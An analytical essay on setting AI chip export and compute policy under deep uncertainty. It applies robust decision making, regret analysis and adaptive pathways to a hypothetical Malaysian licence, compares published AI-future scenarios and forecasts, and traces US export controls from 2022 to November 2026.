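# Planning AI compute policy under deep uncertainty: robust decision making, adaptive pathways and regret analysis

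## Why compute policy cannot wait for agreement on AI forecasts

Compute policy is the government rules and spending that affect who can obtain, build or use large amounts of compute. "Compute" here means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), or the amount of calculation they perform. Compute policy includes export controls on chips, subsidies for chip factories and reporting duties for the largest data centres. Governments make these policies while experts disagree about whether AI will stall, spread gradually through the economy or transform the world within a few years. Planners of reservoirs, flood defences and climate policy have faced similar disagreements, and some have developed methods for finding policies that do acceptably well in many futures and that officials can revise as evidence arrives.

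A licensing decision shows why such methods might help. Suppose a Malaysian company applies to buy 20,000 advanced American AI chips for a data centre that will rent computing time to customers across Asia. An official in Washington has to grant or refuse the licence.

If AI progress stalls, the official should probably approve the export. The exporter would earn its revenue and the chips would become ordinary equipment as they aged, whereas a refusal would annoy a friendly government and send the customer to another supplier, for little gain in security. If AI advances fast enough to shift the balance of power between states while the chips are still in use, approval may give a rival the means to run large numbers of very capable systems, through smuggling or rented access. Even then, refusal might not be the better choice, because it might push Malaysia towards a competing supplier when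 American influence over its data centres mattered most.

In 2026 the United States loosened export controls on AI chips for one country and tightened them for five others. In July it exempted the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there from licence requirements (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Commerce Department cited cooperation against Iran, trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. In November, ABC News reported new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a raised risk of chips reaching unauthorised users (*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). How well either decision turns out depends a good deal on what AI can do by the time the chips wear out, which is still uncertain.

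### What governments can control

AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares these inputs and concludes that compute is the easiest for a government to act on, largely because chips are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and while one user is occupying it, nobody else can. A published algorithm, by contrast, is easy to copy, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

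Chips can also be counted, and their speed and memory can be measured. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of them, which are hard to hide because the buildings that house them need so much power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. The supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produced. Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. More than two years later, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, still describes the chain as extremely concentrated.

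Governments care about what AI systems do, but their rules mostly take effect at a set quantity of chips or computation, which is easy to measure. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises this use of inputs as a substitute for effects. Sastry and colleagues partly agree, conceding that a specialised model trained with little compute can still be dangerous and that better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware.

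Diffusion policy is the part of compute policy that determines which countries and companies abroad get advanced chips or remote access to them. (The spread of AI use through an economy is a separate matter, better called "adoption".) A government makes diffusion policy when it rules on the Malaysian application, but not when it subsidises a domestic data centre, which is another kind of compute policy. Governments usually have two conflicting aims in diffusion policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, said in its November statement that it is committed both to spreading American technology worldwide for legitimate commerce and to keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security (BIS, 2026).

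US compute policy has shifted quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The government formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. For the eighteen months in between, exporters were unsure which parts of the rule still applied.

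Chips will ship or fail to ship while governments wait for experts to agree. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that some of the consequences would be very hard to undo. Governments can track new chips from a handful of factories far more easily than they can find chips that dealers have resold, and once hardware has spread widely, the change may be practically permanent. He recommends caution because nobody may notice when the point of no return passes. His paper is about preserving the ability to restrain AI, so he writes less about what a government loses by refusing sales. Those losses can also last if a customer builds its data centres and software around a competitor's chips. Still, the official with the Malaysian file faces the asymmetry Barnett describes, because it is easier to approve a refused applicant who reapplies next year than to recall a delivered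 chip.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk. She does not know where the ball will land, but everyone agrees on the possible slots, the odds of each and the payout. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) uses the wheel to illustrate the standard theory of rational choice. The theory represents a decision as a table with a row for each action, a column for each possible state of the world and a consequence in every cell. Each state has a probability and each consequence has a value. The rational action is the one with the highest probability-weighted average value.

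Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot fill in that table together. Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the various futures are and how much the various outcomes matter. The Malaysian sale involves all three problems. Analysts disagree about how the system works, because they dispute how much military or scientific advantage a given number of chips confers. They also disagree about the chance of rapid progress. Two officials who shared every factual belief could still weigh an ally's goodwill differently against a small chance of catastrophe.

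According to Kwakkel, most problems combine deep uncertainty with uncertainty that ordinary risk analysis can handle. In such a decision, the second kind would include the delivery time of a server and the price of electricity in Malaysia.

### Predict, then act

The usual way to bring analysis into policy is to predict, then act. Experts agree on a forecast, or on probabilities for several forecasts, and analysts use that to rank the policy options. This works well for roulette and much of insurance, but it tends to fail in one of two ways when uncertainty is deep.

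Waiting for agreement on AI forecasts can end in deadlock. Robert Lempert, who directs a centre for long-range policy at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, observes in Scientia's profile of his work, *Dr Robert Lempert*, that people in a diverse society embrace the predictions that best justify the solutions they already prefer. A chip exporter can find a respectable forecast of slow AI progress, while a legislator who wants tighter controls can find an equally respectable forecast of fast progress. Their argument about an export licence then becomes an argument about the forecast, which nobody can settle before the chips have shipped or the customer has gone elsewhere. Casting doubt on a prediction is also an easy way to block a policy that might be worthwhile even if the prediction is wrong.

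Even if the parties agree on a forecast, it may be wrong. Helgeson notes that planners consider too narrow a set of options when they design for the most likely futures and overrate their knowledge of them. Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of AI capability, and Barnett reports published estimates of that reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, then after three years at the low rate a developer could match it with about 3,700 chips in the same training time. At the high rate, a single chip would be more than enough. Regulators who monitored only large data centres would be well placed at the low rate, but at the high rate they would be unable to detect such training.

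The alternative reverses the order of work. Analysts begin with a policy already under consideration, ask under what conditions it would fail, revise it, and only then ask how plausible the remaining failures are. Helgeson describes a simplified study by Brown and colleagues of the reservoirs that supply metropolitan Boston. They took the existing reservoirs as their first policy and set a goal of a 95 per cent chance of meeting all demand in any given year. They then worked backwards to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the system would miss that goal. Climate scientists then had only to judge how likely those combinations were, instead of forecasting the region's climate in detail.

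Helgeson points out a drawback of this simplicity. "Too dry" covers both trivial and ruinous shortfalls, so the planners learn when the policy fails but not how badly.

For the chip sale, the same approach would start from the draft licence. The official would ask how many chips would have to reach a prohibited user, and how capable AI would have to be by then, for the harm to outweigh the benefits of the sale. If even pessimists think those conditions are unlikely, the official can sign. But the licence needs changing if the conditions look easy to meet, and that should happen before anyone returns to the forecasts.

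### Three methods and where they came from

Robust decision making (RDM) is the fullest version of this approach. Analysts run each candidate policy through many simulated futures, look for the conditions its failures have in common, and use what they find to improve the policy. A robust policy performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

Regret analysis measures how far a policy's result in a given future falls short of the result of the best available policy for that future. This shortfall is called regret. Refusing the Malaysian sale leads to some regret if AI stalls, and approving it could lead to a great deal if AI accelerates.

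Planners use adaptive pathways to decide what to do now, what to postpone, and what observation should prompt the next step. They lay out sequences of actions in advance, so that later changes of course are planned rather than improvised.

Helgeson names RAND in the United States and Deltares, a Dutch water research institute, among the main sources of this work. At RAND the methods grew out of a dispute over military simulations. In the spring of 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the builders of combat models to predict the campaign, with both sides' forces already known. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight, not predictions, and the sceptics questioned what that insight was worth. RAND researchers later answered by running an imperfect model thousands of times under different assumptions and using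 the results to test plans. The Dutch work came from water management, where dikes and storm barriers last longer than any forecast of sea level. Marjolijn Haasnoot, now at Deltares, led the 2013 paper that set out adaptive pathways in their current form.

### Lempert's case and the plain objection

Lempert, who helped create RDM, makes a broader argument for the whole family of methods in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025). He concludes from the rapid growth since about 1950 in human activity and its effects on the planet that some kind of societal transformation is now inevitable, and that it is sure to surprise both experts and decision makers. Predictions made in those conditions can undermine trust in forecasters and hinder good decisions. In a later essay, *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), he calls the situation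 a paradox, because unaided intuition will also fail and the need for expertise has never been greater. He recommends that experts bring several models instead of one and work through the options with the people who must decide and live with the results.

His main example is climate change, which only partly resembles AI. Chip licensing has to deal with faster change than planning for sea-level rise does, and with an adversary who reacts to the policy. He also claims that the methods can repair broken conversations between experts and the public. That is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence from places that have tried the methods.

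The objection is that an official must approve or refuse a sale, and either choice is a bet on whether AI will accelerate. Suppose that approval gains 1 unit of value if AI does not accelerate and loses 9 if it does, while refusal is worth zero in both cases. If p is the probability of acceleration, approval has the higher expected value when (1 − p) − 9p is greater than zero, that is, when p is below 10 per cent. An official who refuses is therefore acting as though the probability were above 10 per cent, even if she never states a number. Robust methods have the same problem, because somebody has to decide which futures to test and what counts as acceptable performance, and those decisions can work like hidden probabilities. Helgeson remarks that the applied methods often lack any recognisable rule for choosing. A reader commenting on Kwakkel's essay argued that people who can list scenarios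 can usually say something about which are likelier, and that simply pursuing robustness may produce outcomes that are predictable and poor.

Kwakkel agreed with the second point, that a policy has to perform well and not just consistently. He replied to the first that some uncertainties, such as the choice between rival modelling techniques, have no meaningful probability. He also observed that people can agree on a course of action while disagreeing about the reasons for it.

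Adding a third option to the licence example shows how that can happen. The option is a staged sale, in which later deliveries depend on inspections of earlier ones. It earns 0.7 units if AI does not accelerate and loses 2 if it does. All the values are invented for illustration.

| Option | AI does not accelerate | AI accelerates | Highest expected value when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve in full | +1 | −9 | below about 4% |
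| Staged sale | +0.7 | −2 | about 4% to 26% |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | above about 26% |

An adviser who puts p at 5 per cent and another who puts it at 25 per cent want opposite things when there are only two options, but both prefer the staged sale once it is added as a third. The objection is correct that they are still betting, but designing a better option let them agree on a policy without agreeing on the odds. Advisers at 1 per cent and 50 per cent would still disagree about what to do.

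The case for the staged sale also depends on whether the inspections work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on an ability to verify how buyers use chips after the sale, but do not provide it. If weak inspections raised the staged sale's loss from 2 units to 6, that option would be best only if p were between about 9 and 10 per cent, and the two advisers would again be arguing about the forecast.

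## The AI futures a policy must withstand

The table for the Malaysian sale had only two columns for the future, one where AI accelerates and one where it does not. That is too coarse for a decision about chips. If AI accelerates, refusing the sale gains the United States little time if rivals can copy each advance within months, but the same 20,000 chips could matter a great deal if rivals struggle to reproduce the leading systems. The other column treats a slump in the whole industry the same as a steady spread of useful AI through the economy. Analysts need a better list of futures before they can test a policy, and several groups have published one.

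### Published sets

In April 2023 the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak sketched five extreme outcomes in *Five Worlds of AI*. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon and AI ends up like nuclear power, useful but far short of early hopes. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI causes a revolution on the scale of the industrial one but remains a tool in human hands. Most people benefit in Futurama, while in AI-Dystopia the technology brings mass surveillance and job losses and enriches a tiny elite. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI improves itself until it resembles a new species, which is benevolent in Singularia and wipes out humanity in Paperclipalypse.

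Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities. In January 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* The 245 forecasters who answered put about 30 per cent on Futurama, 26 on AI-Dystopia and 18 on Singularia, which leaves about a quarter for the other two.

A licensing official testing a chip policy needs futures that differ in the things chips affect, but Aaronson and Barak sort theirs by how well they turn out. Futurama and AI-Dystopia have similar technical assumptions, and Aaronson and Barak concede that two observers could give the same future different names.

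Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman come closer to that in a *Foreign Affairs* essay. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, build their set from three questions:

- Does AI reach superintelligence, far outpacing humans and improving itself, or does it stay "bounded and jagged", with uneven abilities and eventual limits?
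- Can rivals copy breakthroughs easily, or is catching up slow and costly?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on deploying what already exists?

Two possible answers to each of the three questions give eight worlds, and the advice on chips differs between them. If superintelligence is within reach, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as officials can enforce them. If copying is easy because China has a viable alternative to American chips, the controls are essentially useless, but they still gain some time if China is catching up through theft or distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. If progress is bounded, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman expect a grinding contest in innovation, with lower stakes.

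*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) instead emphasises how slowly societies absorb even very good machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, cites the essay for this position. Adoption takes time because firms have to reorganise, regulators have to approve new uses, and workers may resist. Electrification is the usual precedent. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. If AI follows that course, governments will have time to correct mistakes in chip policy, and commercial considerations will matter more in export licensing.

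### Three disagreements beneath the dates

Sarma and colleagues trace most of the dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI) to three questions. They define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Their review adds no new data, but it separates the arguments well.

Forecasters disagree about whether current methods are enough for AI to keep progressing. Optimists observe that models have improved predictably with more compute and data over several orders of magnitude, and see no reason for that to stop. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun reply that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan. Some add that these models could not invent their own successors. Developers may also run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. This disagreement matters a lot for export controls, because whoever holds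 the chips has the advantage if scale is enough, but if progress needs a new idea, a laboratory with fewer chips might have it first.

They also disagree about the speed of adoption, which the review calls "diffusion". ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and very capable systems might solve their own deployment problems. But users can sign up for a product long before it changes how a firm works. In a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed they had been 20 per cent faster. Danish labour data showed minimal effects up to early 2024. Both results concern tools now several generations old. The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed will probably stay relevant for longer, because much of the evidence on AI's usefulness still relies on users' own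 reports.

The remaining dispute is about how fast AI can improve itself. If AI systems take over most AI research, they might make years of progress in months, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. Gradualists expect each step to have visible effects before the next one arrives. Others expect bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory to limit progress no matter how many automated researchers a company has.

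### What the forecasts say

The most widely cited dates come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median estimate gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, by 2047. In a similar 2022 survey, the date was 2060. For the full automation of labour, the 2023 median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 partly to deployment, since full automation requires firms to use the machines, and partly to the wording of the questions. If wording accounts for much of the gap, neither date is a safe basis for planning.

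Newer forecasts are no closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did agree, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, had a median date of 2047.

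Six months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought that an AI company would probably be able to replace even the best human researchers with automated ones during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. This target is harder than the panel's, yet they gave it a higher probability and a date more than ten years earlier.

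The group's own forecast dates have moved quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, a shift that took three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident. The large revision followed in November, mainly because of METR's report on the speed of research at the AI company Anthropic. An export rule tied to these dates would have needed rewriting twice in a year.

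Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of the evidence about faster research but disputes the conclusion. He argues that the need to collect data in other fields might still delay automated AI researchers, and that METR's report has no bearing on that step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gathers other reactions from the same weeks. The safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and many others remained sceptical.

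Recent experience favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months and found nearly all too slow, with superforecasters furthest off. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. This is a reason to give less weight to the panel's late dates, though people who forecast capabilities well over 18 months may still misjudge how soon those capabilities transform an economy.

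Individual forecasters are also very uncertain. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Kokotajlo's distribution before the November revision. It peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but its 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an interval from 3 to 100 years. He recommends "broad timelines" instead of short or long ones.

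### What a fizzle would mean now

In 2023 a fizzle could mean that AI never became good enough to be worth its cost in most jobs. A fizzle in December 2026 would start from a much higher level of capability. AI systems now prove hard theorems, an ability that Aaronson and Barak had placed in their Futurama scenario. In May the Forecasting Research Institute noted that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The median expert on its panel had expected roughly that level by the end of the year.

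AI could fizzle in several ways. Capabilities could plateau, leaving the best models of 2031 little better than today's. Investment could collapse. Adoption could also stall if most firms fail to reorganise around AI, even while models keep improving. Sarma and colleagues list technical limits, compute shortages, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the possible causes, but they do not develop the scenario further. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios for stress-testing policy, does include an AI winter.

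How AI progress fizzles matters for chip policy. In a plateau, existing capabilities would become cheaper and spread, so refusing an export would delay a buyer less and less. An investment collapse could make enforcement harder, because failing data-centre companies would flood the resale market with chips, and Barnett warns that governments struggle to track that market. Sullivan and Feldman have a related worry, and would stop China from buying the intellectual property of bankrupt American AI companies. Export controls might therefore need the most enforcement after a collapse, even though the industry would look less threatening then.

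OpenAI's revenue is one possible sign of such a collapse. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put the annual rate at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence, especially since third-quarter revenue was almost three times its level a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter is more worrying, because it means the company spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. If investors stopped covering the difference, spending on chips could fall sharply while the technology was still improving.

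Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth, and some planned projects will not go ahead.

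A doubling is substantial, but it is slow by the standards of AI. Training compute for leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. At the lower rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Even if AI's own electricity use rose fivefold, more efficient chips, longer training runs and larger shares of the available machines would have to provide the remaining factor of about 200. Training compute will probably grow more slowly than it has. Whether AI progress also slows depends on how much better algorithms can compensate.

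### Six variables and four futures

Analysts can test a policy against these stories once they have turned them into numbers. Six variables cover most of what matters for chips.

Barnett's range of threefold to sixtyfold a year is the starting point for growth in capability per unit of compute, though a plateau would require a lower figure.

Dependence on compute is how much a developer loses when it has fewer chips. Tadepalli suspects that extra compute for experiments explains much of the recent acceleration. If so, a company that lost half its chips might slow by nearly half.

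According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimates that AI-driven research at Anthropic is progressing at about twice the company's historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

How easy it is to catch up with the leading AI models can change within weeks. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only one American model scored higher, and Moonshot had promised to let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A month later, Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026) gave Anthropic's new model a score of 65.

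Adoption could take anywhere from a few years to decades, as electrification did. The severity of misuse or loss of control is the least certain of the six, since it could range from ordinary fraud to the takeover that Christiano fears, and past events do little to narrow that range.

The table gives each variable a range and assigns values to four futures. The numbers are illustrative judgements, set far apart on purpose.

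| Variable | Range to test | Fizzle | Gradual adoption | Fast progress, easy catch-up | Transformative AI, durable lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute the leader needs for a given capability | 1.5 to 60 times | 1.5 times | 3 times | 20 times | 10 times |
| Loss of pace when a developer's compute halves | 5% to 50% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 45% |
| Speed of AI research (historical pace = 1) | 0.5 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
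| Time for a rival to match the leader | 3 to 60 months | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months | 48 months |
| Time until AI does half of today's office work | 3 years to never | Never | 20 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| Damage in a bad year from misuse or loss of control, as a share of world output | 0.01% to 100% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% | 50% or more |

In the fizzle scenario, the Malaysian sale matters mostly for trade and goodwill. Under gradual adoption, it also matters for winning customers, because a data centre built around American chips may keep buying them for twenty years. If progress is fast and catching up is easy, refusing the sale delays a rival by only a few months, and the money might do more good if spent on defences against misuse. The case for refusal or close inspection is strongest if AI is transformative and the lead is durable. In that future, a rival four years behind lacks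 the leader's methods as well as its chips, and diverted hardware could help it close the gap.

The list omits China's intentions because they depend partly on US actions. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence, so analysts do better to model China's behaviour as a response to each policy.

Some planners would give the extreme futures extra attention. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that American leaders foresaw many of the forces behind recent crises but failed to plan for their most challenging forms. Sarma and colleagues add that plans for hard scenarios often serve well in easier ones. This is plausible for contingency plans, which cost little until they are used, but less convincing for export controls, because a refused sale immediately costs the exporter money, even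 if AI progress fizzles.

### What four stories leave out

With just three values for each variable (low, middle and high), there are 729 possible combinations, and the table contains four. It omits, for example, rapid progress inside laboratories with slow adoption outside them. According to Sarma and colleagues, some researchers find this combination especially worrying because outsiders would see little of what was happening. The table also omits an adoption stall, since the fizzle column describes a plateau. A policy could succeed in all four of the table's futures and fail in either of these. The named futures are useful for explaining results to a minister, but the search for failures has to cover the range of each variable.

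The ranges can also be too narrow. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), complains that the slowest scenario offered to one expert panel already described something close to AGI by the end of 2030, so respondents who expected slower progress had no scenario to choose.

Politics is harder to cover than technology. In December 2026, *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looked back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote years earlier. The scenario's technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would turn into agents, but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. All six variables in the table describe technology, its use or its harms, so none would capture a change of government in Malaysia or a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of new chips.

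Policies also change the futures that planners test them against. In an essay for Forethought, Ord considers a world in which transformative AI arrives in 2035. He suggests that by then export controls might have backfired by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and thirteen years to improve it. In the table's terms, a control meant to preserve a 48-month lead could help shrink it to four months.

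## The policy options, their delays and how rivals respond

Officials can put an export control into force within days, but the chip industry a rival builds in response takes years to grow. In the backfire Ord describes, the control works at first and fails later. Planners testing a compute policy therefore need to know how soon each measure takes effect, how easily officials can undo it, how much it reveals about where the chips are, and what buyers do when a government blocks a sale.

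### Export licences, 2022 to 2025

A licence requirement changes who can buy new chips. Exporters have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who the buyer is, so officials learn about intended sales, though much less about what happens after delivery. Chips that a country already owns keep working, so a new restriction has more effect over time, as those chips age and developers need more.

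The current controls date from 7 October 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which updated the controls a year later, states that their aim was to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a broader attempt to strangle the whole Chinese AI industry. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives its armed forces the best commercial AI, so controls that exempted civilian companies would not have held back the military.

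CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS's early limits for relying on the speed at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. BIS also underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. It revised its chip rules four times before the end of 2024.

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration extended licensing of AI chip exports to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* paired the new controls with exceptions for buyers in countries that raised no security concern. In practice, the rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy fairly freely, while most other countries, including Malaysia, faced caps. The third tier, which Asia Times describes as the countries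 most likely to divert or misuse chips, included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that the rule also covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, if the developer kept them private and training took more than 10^26 operations.

The Diffusion Rule would have given BIS much more information about where chips went. As JD Supra explains, one of the rule's licence exceptions required exporters to notify BIS before any shipment with a total processing performance (TPP) of 3,200,000 or more. TPP, the measure used in US export rules, multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and the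 notification threshold equals only about 200 H200s.

BIS never received those reports. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The rule may still have had a lasting effect. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, argues that the caps showed other governments that the United States was willing and able to restrict their access to compute. Some close allies were already calling for alternatives to American suppliers.

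### Reversals on sales to China

In April 2025 Washington began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. On 30 September it extended export restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms. China retaliated with sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, though Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, says American tariffs also provoked the limits. Both sides then backed down for a year. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the subsidiaries rule from 10 November, about six weeks after BIS issued it.

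The largest reversal came in January 2026. BIS had presumed that it would refuse any application to sell China a chip as fast as the H200, but Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP that also met a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, was too fast to qualify. Officials learn less from each application when they hurry, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

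Chinese buyers still waited seven months because Beijing also had to issue import licences. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Washington had reportedly cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and then ended shipments without saying why. Around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, far below the usual price. Nvidia may have sold many of them in other quarters, or the stockpile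 estimate may be too high.

BIS could allow sales to China again with one rule change, but the sales also needed Beijing's consent. A planner who assumed that lifting a control would restore the old trade would have been badly wrong in 2026.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent the chips they could not buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing time over a network was not an export.

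BIS filed the new rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which let the agency skip the usual round of public comment beforehand (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but companies are already complying. BIS has to enforce the rule but says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual.

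Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes these main changes:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any country on a US arms-embargo list that includes China. The data centre itself can be in any foreign country.
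- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports.
- The government formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- Chip factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chips fall outside the controls.

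A volume above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP counts as significant. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers years after buying its chips. Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or stop. BIS will judge applications case by case.

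The limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows 758 H200s, at 15,824 TPP each. The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 36,000 TPP, so the limit allows about 333 of them. Either cluster would be small, with a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second. If the chips sustained 40 per cent of that, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take more than ten years.

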